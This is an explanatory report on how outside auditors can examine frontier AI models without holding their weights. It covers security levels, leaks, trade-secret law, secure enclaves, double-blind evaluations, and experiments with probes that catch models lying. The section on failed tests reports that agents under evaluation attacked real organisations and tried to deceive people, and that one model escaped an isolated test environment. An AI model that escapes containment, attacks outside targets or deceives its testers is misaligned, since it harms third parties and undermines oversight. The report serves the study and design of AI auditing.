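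Copying the weights to a new machine or site adds more risk than giving another person access, because the machine has its own software flaws and administrators, and the site has its own locks, visitors and cleaners. Sending a copy to an auditor's office also goes against RAND's advice that developers keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems.

Much of this argument, though, is about people holding copies of the weights. To reduce that risk, RAND recommends software that lets authorised people use the weights but makes them hard to copy, and notes that most uses don't require flexible access to the whole file. An auditor who worked through the same software would be one more person with access, but would not create a new copy. RAND also counts some outsiders as part of good security. It recommends mandatory external reviews and, for better-protected companies,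 an elite outside team that can see the system's design and code while trying to break in. That team tests the company's security and doesn't study the model, but it shows that a company can give outsiders deep access and still have strong security.

### Five levels of security

RAND grades security by the strongest attacker that a system could probably keep out. It calls the levels SL1 to SL5.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures RAND lists |
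|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication, access controls, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, monitoring of all copies, external security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Tight limits on who has access, software that resists copying, two independent layers of security |
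| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret material, eight independent layers |

Insiders, who first appear at SL3, are the threat most relevant to audits, because an auditor with deep access is in much the same position as an employee. RAND describes insiders as one of the biggest risks to a system that has only reached SL2. In 2024, it considered SL5 not yet possible and thought developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

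These levels also show why developers are reluctant to hand over files. If a company at SL3 gives a copy to an auditor at SL1, an amateur may be able to steal the copy, however well the company protects the original. Few small evaluators could afford the guards, specialised hardware and round-the-clock staff that the higher levels demand.

According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, frontier companies are now at roughly RAND's SL3, which would leave them exposed to capable states. The estimate is rough because RAND offers its levels as guidance, not as a standard that a company can pass or fail. The developers' own documents are hard to compare with it. OpenAI describes its controls and says its programme follows international security standards such as ISO 27001, which do not translate directly into RAND's levels. In 2025, Google DeepMind's safety framework recommended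 security from about SL2 to about SL4, depending on the model's capabilities. Anthropic said that year that it had met its own standard for protecting its most capable models. That standard excluded insiders who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights, whereas RAND's SL3 is supposed to cover insiders.

Both sides can cite the SL3 estimate. A developer can argue that a company already struggling to keep foreign spies out should not create more ways in. An auditor can reply that refusing audits will not keep spies out of such a company either, and that a company's account of its own security needs checking. Brundage and colleagues include security claims in their definition of an audit for this reason.

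### What leaks and failed tests have shown

Meta's LLaMA is still the clearest case of weights leaking through outside access. Meta granted researchers access case by case, under a noncommercial licence. About a week after Meta announced the model, a link to the files appeared on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people had already downloaded them, and RAND considers the leak irreversible.

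The LLaMA leak shows that vetting and a licence cannot keep weights secret once many people hold the file. It is much weaker evidence about auditors who run analyses on a developer's own servers, because they have no file to post. It also does not show that every leak is a disaster. Meta probably would not have released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download in July 2023 if the first leak had caused a catastrophe. This offers only limited reassurance about frontier models in 2026, which are far more capable.

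RAND also mentions an arguable second case, from January 2024, when the French company Mistral confirmed that a version of one of its older models had leaked. Its chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access, and in this case too the outsider had the model file.

An incident in April 2026 is closer to what developers fear from auditors. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes reports that an unauthorised group gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day the model's limited release began. This shows that unauthorised people can exploit the access a developer gives to outsiders, even when the developer sends those outsiders no files. However, access to a model does not provide a copy of its weights, and Anthropic could still cut the group off.

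In July 2026 two outside evaluators discovered that models had attacked real targets during their tests. One was Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which was testing how well AI agents could break into a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had deliberately left the agents connected to the internet and turned off the filters that block misuse. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, including attempts to deceive them. The activity began on July 25. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and contained the incident within about an hour. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no resulting harm. The agents did not try to break out of their test environment or attack AISI's own systems.

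Models being tested by the evaluation company Irregular were connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. The earliest happened in April, about three months before anyone noticed. OpenAI's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026) reports that one of the company's models also broke into a real website during Irregular's tests.

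None of these accounts reports any exposure of weights. Anthropic says that no model copied itself out and that the test machines had no access to its sensitive internal systems. AISI's and OpenAI's accounts do not mention weights. The tests measured what the models could do, so the evaluators did not need to read activations or hold the weights. The incidents are therefore poor evidence that deep access leaks weights, but better evidence for the Frontier Model Forum's demand that assessors prove their readiness first, because capable organisations made basic mistakes and, in Irregular's case, took months to notice. Experience did not prevent these mistakes. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the company's chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND report.

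Auditors can point out that developers made mistakes too. Anthropic says that both it and Irregular could have checked the connections beforehand and watched the tests more closely. The more sophisticated escape that month was from a developer's own environment. OpenAI's models used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test and reach Hugging Face's systems. Keeping evaluations in-house would not have prevented that. OpenAI responded to the outside incidents by reviewing how it agrees on isolation, credentials and monitoring with its testers, and said it wanted to preserve independent evaluation.

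### What a rival could learn

Developers can keep weights on a server, but their methods also exist in code, documents and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these methods algorithmic insights and consider them harder to protect than weights. They are also very valuable, since better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

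A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, whereas a stolen model works immediately but does not improve. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who had obtained this technique before it was published could have made each of their later models much more useful.

Some of the best ideas are short enough to give away in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways that methods could leak, and the experts they consulted thought that even weak adversaries could exploit leaks through people, such as careless talk at a conference. This risk is the developers' strongest argument against letting auditors read training records or sit among the staff, because auditors can still remember what they read on a secure computer.

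A thief without the means to use a training recipe could still sell it to someone better equipped. The recipe might stay valuable for years, or only for weeks if another company discovers the same methods. But an auditor seldom needs the whole recipe to answer a question about safety.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that few people know all of it. Developers could do the same with auditors, giving one the training data and another the graders. But some problems may only be visible to someone who sees several pieces together. For instance, an auditor who saw only a few training tasks could easily miss the kind of slight pressure across hundreds of them that worries Apollo Research.

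### What trade-secret law protects

Showing a trade secret to an auditor doesn't normally end its legal protection, though developers sometimes talk as if it would. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, business or technical information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it and can't easily find it out by proper means. A European Union directive from the same year sets a very similar test. Unpublished weights and training methods comfortably fit both definitions, but a method that the company has described in a paper does not.

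A company can share a trade secret and still have taken "reasonable measures" to protect it. Companies routinely share secrets with suppliers, contractors and lawyers, and the law expects them to limit access and have recipients promise confidentiality. The US Supreme Court explained in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that an owner loses a trade secret by disclosing it to people who have no duty to protect it. An auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement has that duty, so the developer normally keeps its trade secret. If the auditor then uses or reveals it in breach of the agreement, the developer can sue for damages and ask a court to order the auditor to stop.

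A company that lets an evaluator's duty of confidentiality expire may find it harder to argue that it took reasonable measures to protect its trade secrets. OpenAI's contracts with evaluators avoid this problem by exempting trade secrets from the two-year limit on confidentiality.

Even a good agreement can't repair some kinds of damage. If someone posts the weights online, a court can punish whoever did it but cannot make the weights secret again. A small evaluator could never pay damages on the scale of a frontier model's training costs. An agreement also binds only the people who accept it, so it would not cover a foreign intelligence service that hacks an auditor. The theft would still be illegal, but the developer would need a defendant that a court could reach. Jones (2026), a policy lead at Failure-First AI Research, describes a similar difficulty with Chinese companies that allegedly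 copy American models by training on those models' answers, in breach of the terms of service.

Prosecutors have had more success when the thief was an employee they could arrest. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of stealing information about the company's AI infrastructure. Jones calls it the first AI-related economic espionage case. Ding took documents, which leaves evidence. Proving that a rival had used an idea an auditor remembered would be much harder, particularly since the law allows companies to discover the same idea independently or work it out from a product they obtained lawfully. Jones adds that no court has yet decided whether extracting secrets from a model's answers counts as trade-secret theft.

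Auditors also worry that an agreement written to protect weights can stop them from disclosing bad news if, like OpenAI's, it covers their own findings. The US act still protects people who confidentially report a suspected violation of law to the government or a lawyer, and the EU directive protects those who reveal misconduct in the public interest. But it may not be illegal for a model to deceive its testers, so an auditor who discovered such deception might have no protected way to warn anyone.

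Auditors therefore want agreements to separate a company's secrets from their own conclusions. An auditor could report that a model had misled its testers, for example, without revealing how the company trained it. Developers can fairly answer that a finding may itself be dangerous to publish if attackers could learn from it which safeguard fails, but that risk justifies a delay or a few deletions more easily than permanent silence. These clauses do not prove that any developer has used one to bury an unfavourable result, though outsiders would have trouble finding out if one had.

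## The case that auditors can look inside without holding a copy

Auditors want to analyse a model in depth, and developers want to keep the only copy of its weights. Both are usually possible, because an auditor usually doesn't need the file to do the analysis. Chatbot customers already use weights they never see. People who take the middle position in this dispute think developers can extend that arrangement to deeper work, such as training probes and tracing gradients.

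Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, call this structured access. They take the term from Shevlane, who used it for a controlled interaction that stops users from doing harm with a system and from copying it to escape the restrictions. Bucknall and Trager wanted researchers to have only the access they needed for their work, but companies' interfaces offered much less than that at the time. None of the 25 interpretability papers in their survey relied on a company's interface alone. Fourteen studied models that the researchers' own organisations had built, nine studied openly available models and two used a mixture.

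### Sending the analysis to the model

The simplest design is a research interface that works like the one paying customers use but accepts more kinds of requests. Suppose an auditor wants a probe that detects lying. The auditor uploads a few thousand examples of honest and dishonest answers and names the layer of the network to examine. The developer's computers run the model on each example, train the probe on the activations, and test it on examples left out of the training. The auditor receives the probe's accuracy and can then submit new conversations for the probe to classify.

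Auditors can study a model's activations while the activations stay on the developer's machines. Bucknall and Trager point out that a researcher may be able to train a probe without seeing the values it reads. A researcher can also switch off part of a model and see what changes without knowing what that part contained.

The small network with eight weights shows why this helps. An auditor could recover its whole first layer from three inputs, but only because the interface displayed the activations. If the interface had shown only whether h₁ was larger than h₂, the same inputs would have given three yes-or-no answers, far too few to determine four numbers.

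In this design, the developer sees everything, including the auditor's examples and results. It also bears most of the cost, because its engineers have to build the interface and its chips have to run the requests, while the auditor needs only a login. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, an early GovAI article, suggested special logins that would give researchers deeper access than commercial users get.

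The main weakness is that an interface with a fixed menu can only run the tools its builders thought of. A more flexible interface is more useful but makes it harder to tell what a request might reveal. Casper and colleagues note that a ban on sharing weights is neither necessary nor sufficient for security. Sharing a small subset of the weights would probably do no harm. But if an auditor receives the product of a weight and an activation, and knows the activation, the auditor can calculate the weight by division. They suggest a process in which developers can object to specific requests and someone else settles the dispute. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make an interface comprehensive, flexible and secure at once.

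Auditors can also draw wrong conclusions when they know too little about the model behind an interface. Bucknall and Trager describe a researcher who explained a model's behaviour by assuming that its developer had trained it on human feedback. After publication, the researcher learned from several credible sources that the developer hadn't. Bucknall and Trager therefore want research interfaces to come with details of the model's training, and to keep old versions available so that others can repeat a test. They left reading activations out of the core features they recommended in 2023, partly because most evaluations then needed only inputs and outputs. They expected that to change if interpretability methods matured.

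### Writing code for a model one cannot see

An auditor who finds the menu too limited could write the analysis from scratch and ask the developer to run it. But it is hard to write working code for a model one has never seen. Casper and colleagues describe a solution in which the developer gives the auditor a mock model, which accepts the same commands as the real one and returns results in the same format, but has made-up contents. The auditor has complete access to the mock and uses it to find mistakes in the code. The developer then reads the finished code, runs it on the real model and sends back the agreed results.

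Writing code against a mock model lets auditors use methods the developer never planned for. Before running the code on the real model, the developer can check that it doesn't copy the weights into the results, though a reviewer could miss a well-hidden leak. The mock may also reveal something about the real model's design, such as how many layers it has.

A mock helps an auditor find programming errors but can't show whether an idea works. A probe trained on made-up activations has nothing to detect. The auditor could rehearse on an openly available model, but a method that works there may fail on the developer's model. If the submitted code then gets a poor result, the auditor has to guess why.

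Auditors looking for unknown problems rarely know all their questions in advance. They notice an odd result and run another test to follow it up, and most of these leads go nowhere. If the developer has to approve every step, auditors will follow fewer leads. The developer will also learn what they suspect, which may not matter in a routine check but could matter a great deal if they think the developer is hiding something.

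### Working in the developer's building

The most flexible option is to bring the auditor to the model. The developer sets up a secure room with computers that can reach the model but have no outside connection. The auditor can look at weights and activations directly, follow up on surprises within minutes and ask the staff questions. Only results that the developer has checked leave the room. Hurel and colleagues call this setup a "no-export" environment.

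Casper and colleagues think secure rooms would let auditors work more flexibly and efficiently than an interface would, while keeping the risk of a leak low. They compare the idea to nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Those inspections show that a sensitive industry can accept outside inspectors. But nuclear inspectors work under treaties, and Casper and colleagues are unsure whether AI companies could enforce security rules as firmly on visiting auditors as on employees.

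Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, also preferred on-site work but called it "currently unfeasible" because no world authority oversees AI and governments may suspect foreign inspectors of spying. These political obstacles are a good reason not to expect compulsory international inspections soon, but a weaker reason to rule out voluntary visits. Tlaie and Farrell recommended voluntary visits in the meantime, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since begun to allow them.

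Secure rooms are expensive for auditors, who have to travel and may need to stay for weeks. A small organisation can't keep staff at five companies at once. Hosting many audits is also hard for developers, because each visit takes up space, equipment and the time of someone who checks what leaves the room. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) makes the related point that routine scrutiny will need simpler bureaucracy and technical systems that scale.

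A locked room keeps the weights in, but auditors still leave with whatever they remember about the company's methods. The developer can also watch everything that happens on its own machines, so it can see any secret test questions an auditor runs there.

### Locking up the model and the test together

Auditors keep their test questions secret because questions that reach the developer may end up in the training data, even by accident, and the model will then do better on the test without becoming any safer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements protect evaluators' secrets particularly poorly. The developer can read any questions sent through a normal interface. Auditors could avoid this by running the model themselves, but then they would have the weights.

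A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, is meant to keep both secrets. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes it as a protected slice of a computer's processor and memory. Normally, whoever runs a computer can read its memory. A chip with an enclave encrypts the enclave's memory with a key it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when it stops. The program inside can use the data, but the company that owns the machine can read only the encrypted version.

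A remote auditor still has to know that the machine is an enclave and is running the agreed program. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how remote attestation provides this assurance. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. As the machine starts up, it computes a hash of each layer of software before that layer runs. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if even one character of the file changes. The chip then signs a report containing these hashes and a random number the auditor has just sent. The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old report.

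The auditor sends the test only if every fingerprint matches the expected one. To get the expected fingerprints, the auditor can build the same software from its public source code and hash the result, or ask someone they trust to do it. The developer makes the same checks before sending the weights.

Attestation proves which program is running but not that the program is safe. A genuine enclave could run a program that posts the weights online, so both sides have to read the code first. The enclave's operating system should also have no remote login, keyboard or screen through which someone could interfere.

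This causes a further problem when the code itself is secret, as a developer's software for running its model often is. Trask and colleagues propose letting either side black out parts of its code, provided the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list. The list might include adding and multiplying large tables of numbers but no function that can send data out of the enclave. The other side can then be confident that the hidden code doesn't send its secrets anywhere, even without seeing how the code works.

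### One request from start to finish

In 2024 the non-profit OpenMined tried out an enclave with staff from Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute. Nobody risked any real secrets. GPT-2, a small public model, stood in for Anthropic's private models, and five rows from a public set of biology questions stood in for the institute's confidential tests. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe how a request went through the system:

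1. Anthropic and the institute each set up a server that held the stand-in for its secret and a mock version of it.
2. A researcher examined the mocks, wrote an evaluation in the programming language Python, and submitted it with rules on what could go in, how it could run and what could come out.
3. Both organisations read the code and rules, could check the enclave's attestation for themselves, and signed their approval.
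4. The servers sent the model and questions through encrypted channels to the enclave, on a Microsoft cloud machine with an Nvidia H100 chip, and the enclave ran the evaluation.
5. The enclave released the result to the researcher, removed any remaining data and shut down.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the evaluation and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent almost all the rest creating the evaluation and agreeing to it.

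Half an hour of discussion is short for a single evaluation, but it adds up when an auditor wants to explore a model. If an auditor ran 100 small analyses and each needed another 27 minutes of discussion, the discussions alone would take 45 hours. The organisations could approve a whole family of analyses at once, but they would then know less about what each one might reveal. Analyses of a proprietary model would also take longer to approve than those of GPT-2, because GPT-2 had no secrets to protect.

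The pilot let the researcher see the model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its layers. This didn't matter for a public model, but many developers would object. Participants also complained about the amount of technical detail. They wanted something like a web browser's padlock icon, which shows people that a connection is secure without making them inspect the certificates.

### A trial with real secrets

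In August 2026, Google announced the first such test of a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls the test "double-blind" because the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts. Google could not see the model's responses either, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

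AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute tested the model. AVERI used prompts from a reserve that the benchmark group MLCommons had never shown to any model, on subjects including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI's staff encrypted these prompts before the test, then decrypted the outputs and judged them. The Singapore institute used its own private prompts to see whether the model would produce content that is harmful specifically in Singapore.

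Trask and colleagues put the extra computation at less than 5%, citing Nvidia's 2023 account of its own chips. As in the earlier pilot, the human work took longer than the computation. The main delays came from legal agreements and code review.

The trial shows that two organisations will trust an enclave with secrets they care about. It is much weaker evidence that auditors can look inside a model, because the evaluators had only black-box access. They sent prompts, which the enclave protected unusually well, and read the outputs. An enclave could also run approved code that trains a probe or traces gradients, but someone still has to demonstrate this on a commercially valuable model.

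Even the protection was incomplete, and the evaluators still relied on Google at several of the points where an enclave is supposed to make trust unnecessary. Some of Google's code remained secret because rewriting it with functions from an agreed list would have taken too much engineering, a limitation AVERI knew about and accepted. Outsiders also couldn't fully rebuild the operating system to check its fingerprint, because Google's build process uses private signing keys. Google's own service signed and verified the attestation report.

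Model size is another limit. Tlaie and Farrell wrote in March 2025 that nobody knew whether enclaves could handle models with billions of weights. The Gemini trial largely answers that question, since a commercial model of this kind almost certainly has billions. But the trial used a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips just to hold the weights. The chips would have to exchange data constantly, and Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warned after the 2024 pilot that the timing of those exchanges could reveal details of the model. Trask and colleagues describe a version that runs across many machines as the next milestone.

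NIST, the US standards agency, is also working with OpenMined and plans to use the results in voluntary standards. These may speed up the slow process of reaching agreement, since organisations wouldn't have to invent the terms each time.

### How an enclave can fail

An enclave is only as secure as the chip it runs on, and someone with physical access to the server can sometimes get at the data inside. Trask and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that a cloud company couldn't recover the data even by physically inspecting the memory. In 2025 academic researchers published several attacks on enclaves in Intel and AMD server chips that used a cheap device placed between the processor and the memory. By watching or altering the encrypted traffic, they could get at protected data and in some cases extract the keys that sign attestation reports. Someone with such a key can make an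 ordinary machine look like a secure enclave.

The attackers needed physical access to the server and usually control of its operating system, so a remote hacker could not simply repeat the attacks. Chipmakers generally don't promise that their enclaves will prevent such attacks.

The risk from a physical attack depends on who has the machine. If it is in the developer's data centre, the developer already has the weights, so an attack mainly threatens the auditor. The developer could read the auditor's questions or fake the attestation the auditor relies on. If the auditor has the machine, a successful attack could expose the weights, so developers have good reason to insist on hosting the enclave themselves. An independent cloud company may be a better host for the auditor, but then both sides have to trust its staff and physical security.

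Software mistakes are a more ordinary danger. Meta uses enclaves to run AI features on WhatsApp messages without being able to read them. Trail of Bits, a security company, audited the system. Its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them serious enough that attackers might have got around the privacy protections. The audit gave Meta the chance to fix problems, but Meta has far more security engineers than any AI evaluator, and its design still needed outside help.

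Such reviews take a lot of work. When NCC Group (2025) examined Google's Private AI Compute, a system for processing users' data privately, ten consultants spent 100 person-days on it. They did not examine the underlying platform that uses AMD's enclave technology. An evaluator with a few dozen employees couldn't do a review of that size for every developer, though one good review could serve many audits if developers used the same system.

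### Proofs about hidden weights

Cryptography might let auditors avoid relying on a chipmaker. With homomorphic encryption, a computer can calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer, so an auditor's computer could test a model without being able to read its weights. Tlaie and Farrell think this would suit remote audits well but say it is far from ready for modern language models.

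A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. In the small network, "yes" never scores below "no", and an auditor who sees the last four weights can verify this. A developer could prove it without showing the weights. It would first publish a commitment, which binds it to the weights without revealing them. It would then prove that, for each activation, the committed weight leading to "yes" is at least as large as the one leading to "no" (1 against 0.5 and 3 against −1). Because the activations can't be negative, this guarantees that "yes" never scores below "no". The auditor checks the proof and learns that both comparisons hold, but doesn't learn the weights themselves.

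For a frontier model, a more realistic proof would show that the committed model got a certain score on a certain test. Even this is demanding, because generating a proof takes far more computation than running the model once. Tlaie and Farrell mention concrete proposals for machine-learning models but say it is not yet clear whether they work for the largest ones.

Proofs are also better suited to audits that check a result both sides have defined precisely, such as a score above a legal threshold. An auditor who suspects a problem but doesn't know what it is can't specify a statement for the developer to prove.

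### Is it the model that customers use?

In all these designs, the auditor studies whatever model the developer's computers provide and can't be sure it is the one the developer sells. A dishonest developer could substitute a safer model, and a careless one could connect the wrong version. A copy of the weights would at least let the auditor check later whether the file had changed, although the developer could have sent the wrong file.

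Tlaie and Farrell suggest checking a model's hash, a fingerprint of its file, before an evaluation and recording the submitted model in a log that nobody can alter without detection. If a dispute arises, the auditor can show which file the developer supplied. But this doesn't show which model customers get unless the computers that serve them report hashes too.

It is technically possible to check that a commercial service runs the same model an auditor tested. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in an enclave and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, its supporting software and its system prompt. An auditor could compare that list with the versions they tested. However, the developer would have to run its whole commercial service in enclaves, which is a much bigger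 request than using one for an audit.

Matching fingerprints would also be too strict in some cases. Developers often compress a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, which completely changes the file's hash even if the model behaves almost identically. Matching would also miss some changes, because a developer could leave the weights alone but weaken the filters around them. An easier check is to send the same prompts to the audited model and the public one and compare the answers. This would catch a crude substitution, but probably not a careful one.

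### What still depends on people

Tlaie and Farrell sort the threats to remote audits by how capable an attacker has to be and how much the threat depends on malicious intent. At one extreme, an elite spy agency measures a chip's power use to infer details of the model. At the other, someone accidentally posts an access key publicly. Enclaves and cryptography do little about the posted key, because the system treats anyone who uses it as the auditor.

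Hurel and colleagues matched each risk of outside access with technical controls, working procedures and contract terms. The table gives the main ones.

| Risk | Technical controls | Procedures | Contract terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Enclaves; environments that block exports | Staff screening; logged sessions; rules for storing transcripts | Protection of intellectual property; destruction of data |
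| Capability reconstruction | Separated systems; interfaces limited to one task | Need-to-know approval; review of query patterns | Non-compete clauses; ban on collecting outputs to train another model |
| Jailbreaks | Fine-tuning in an isolated copy | Short periods of access; coordinated disclosure | Responsible disclosure |
| Use of the model to cause harm | Access that depends on clearance or purpose | Vetting of evaluators | Reporting of dangerous abilities within a set number of hours; protection for good-faith research |
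| Accidental exposure | Tools that stop data from leaving | Security training; plans for unexpected discoveries | Notice of incidents |
| Stolen credentials | Several login checks; hardware keys; minimal permissions | Monitoring for unusual activity | Security assessment before access; notice of breaches |
| Access that outlasts the audit | Credentials that expire automatically | Regular access checks; a checklist for departures | Fixed end dates |

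Hurel and colleagues make developers responsible for all the technical controls, and both developers and evaluators responsible for nearly everything else. This is reasonable, since a developer can build an enclave but can't make another organisation's staff keep their passwords safe. Oddly, the table has no row for tampering with a model, even though Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to alter a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access. The closest control, isolated fine-tuning, is listed under jailbreaks.

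Some of the most useful controls are ordinary limits on login tokens. In August 2025 Google reported that thieves had stolen login tokens from a chatbot made by Salesloft and used them to take large amounts of data from its customers' Salesforce accounts. A thief could use an auditor's stolen token to get into a research interface in the same way. The token would be useless after the audit if it expired when the audit ended, and if it allowed only one kind of analysis, a thief who found it during the audit couldn't do much more than the auditor could.

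Expiry dates don't erase what an auditor remembers, so only the auditor's honesty and a contract protect that knowledge. Developers can ask for a non-compete clause, but if each developer demanded one broad enough to require exclusivity, auditors could not compare companies and would depend on a single client for their income.

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors may pose less risk of leaking secrets than employees do, since AI companies regularly try to hire each other's researchers. They point to finance, where auditors routinely handle valuable secrets. Financial auditors receive formal training in confidentiality, sign detailed terms of engagement and, in the United States, must also follow common standards and conflict-of-interest rules that regulators enforce. An AI auditor bound only by a contract faces fewer consequences for a breach. Tlaie and Farrell recommend similar training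 for AI auditors, including simulated breaches, but warn that confidentiality rules should not weaken protection for whistleblowers.

Vetting addresses the risk of an authorised person with bad intentions, which encryption can't. A background check may reveal debts or ties to a competitor, but it will not reliably identify someone who later changes their mind or gives in to blackmail. Vetting can also shrink the pool of auditors, particularly if a developer rejects foreigners or critics in the name of security. An outside body could do the screening so that the developer doesn't choose its own auditors.

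Logs discourage misuse and help people reconstruct what happened, but only if someone reads them. After the first break-in during Irregular's tests, it took about three months for anyone to read the logs. Detailed logs also show the developer what the auditor is investigating. In the 2024 enclave pilot, both organisations received a log of the actions in the project, so at least neither had the only record.

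Contracts matter most after something has gone wrong. They can require an evaluator to report a breach quickly, destroy its data and pay for some of the damage. They can also protect the evaluator from lawsuits, and Hurel and colleagues include liability waivers for good-faith research. A developer will want such a waiver to exclude carelessness, and an evaluator will want it to cover honest mistakes, so they need to agree beforehand on how to distinguish the two.

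## How much better audits become with deeper access

When an auditor finds nothing wrong with a commercial model, nobody can tell whether the model is sound or the audit was poor. So researchers mostly measure what deeper access adds using models whose faults they already know, often because they planted them. They give auditors different tools and compare what they find. Most of these experiments are recent and small, and their results don't all agree.

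### Can more data make up for less access?

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated auditors with different amounts of access, data and compute. Data meant the number of queries or example conversations, and compute meant the size of the probe, which here is a small neural network that the auditor trains to reach a verdict. Access increased in steps, from only the model's answer, to the scores or log-probabilities behind it, to the activations of one layer after another, starting with the layer nearest the output. They ran every combination 64 times with different random choices.

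In the first of their three audits, Goyal and colleagues estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average decisions for two groups. If a model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. They trained 1,650 small classifiers, some deliberately unfair, and allowed the auditor 4 to 100 queries per estimate. With larger probes, extra queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A bigger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and access to internals by only 0.01 to 0.03. A fairness gap is a property of a model's outputs, so an auditor who has seen enough outputs has little left to learn from the internals.

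The second audit looked for a cheating developer. The auditor sends a query, and the developer returns the model's response to the most similar input that flips the answer. For instance, if the auditor asks about an applicant whom a hiring model rejects, the company might send back the result for a similar applicant whom the model accepts. The auditor has to identify which responses came from a different input.

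Goyal and colleagues scored this audit by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen manipulated response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Suppose a detector gives three manipulated responses scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest ones 0.5 and 0.2. The manipulated response scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

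Auditors who saw only yes-or-no answers scored about 0.50, however many queries they sent, because a "yes" looks the same whichever input produced it. Seeing the raw score raised the average by 0.08, and seeing the layer nearest the output added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input added another 0.05, probably because it still carries details of the input that later layers have lost, which brought the average to about 0.69. This average includes auditors with very little data, so those with more data did better.

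In this test, the developer swaps the input but hands over the real activations it produces. A developer could forge the activations too, though Goyal and colleagues reasonably point out that forging several consistent layers is harder than changing an answer. An enclave that runs the auditor's own query and signs a record of the software would address this kind of cheating more directly, without showing anyone the activations.

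### Catching a model in a lie

The third audit is the closest to how Apollo Research wants to use activations. Goyal and colleagues used conversations with four openly available language models with 24 billion to 72 billion weights. Each model judged whether simple statements were true or false, under hidden instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The auditor saw the question and the reply but not the instructions, and had to decide whether the reply was a lie.

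| What the auditor could see | AUROC with 100 conversations | AUROC with 3,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text only | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Also log-probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Also one layer of activations | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Also five more layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

These are averages over the four models for the largest probe. An auditor with one layer of activations and 100 conversations did slightly better than an auditor with 3,000 conversations and no activations. Adding the remaining layers made little difference, so a developer could give auditors most of the benefit by sharing activations from a single layer near the output. With 3,000 conversations, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 to the score on average. Probe size mattered more with 100 conversations and one layer of activations, where it changed the score by 0.07 to 0.10, depending on the model.

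The averages hide large differences between models. A probe given only the reply text scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma, and full access added just 0.08. On Mistral's model it scored 0.78, and full access added 0.21. Mistral's was also the only model on which 3,000 conversations with log-probabilities beat 100 with one layer of activations. An auditor would not know beforehand which of these a new model resembled.

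There is also some doubt about what the probes detected. The probe never saw the hidden instructions, but the model had read them, and its activations may have carried traces of them, so a probe could score well by recognising that someone had told the model to lie. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and their next test makes it look likely. They tried the same probes on other kinds of lies: denying that the model knew the answer to a dangerous question, choosing a wrong answer to one, and misdescribing the model's own character. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For wrong answers from Meta's Llama model, it was 0.49, which is no better than guessing.

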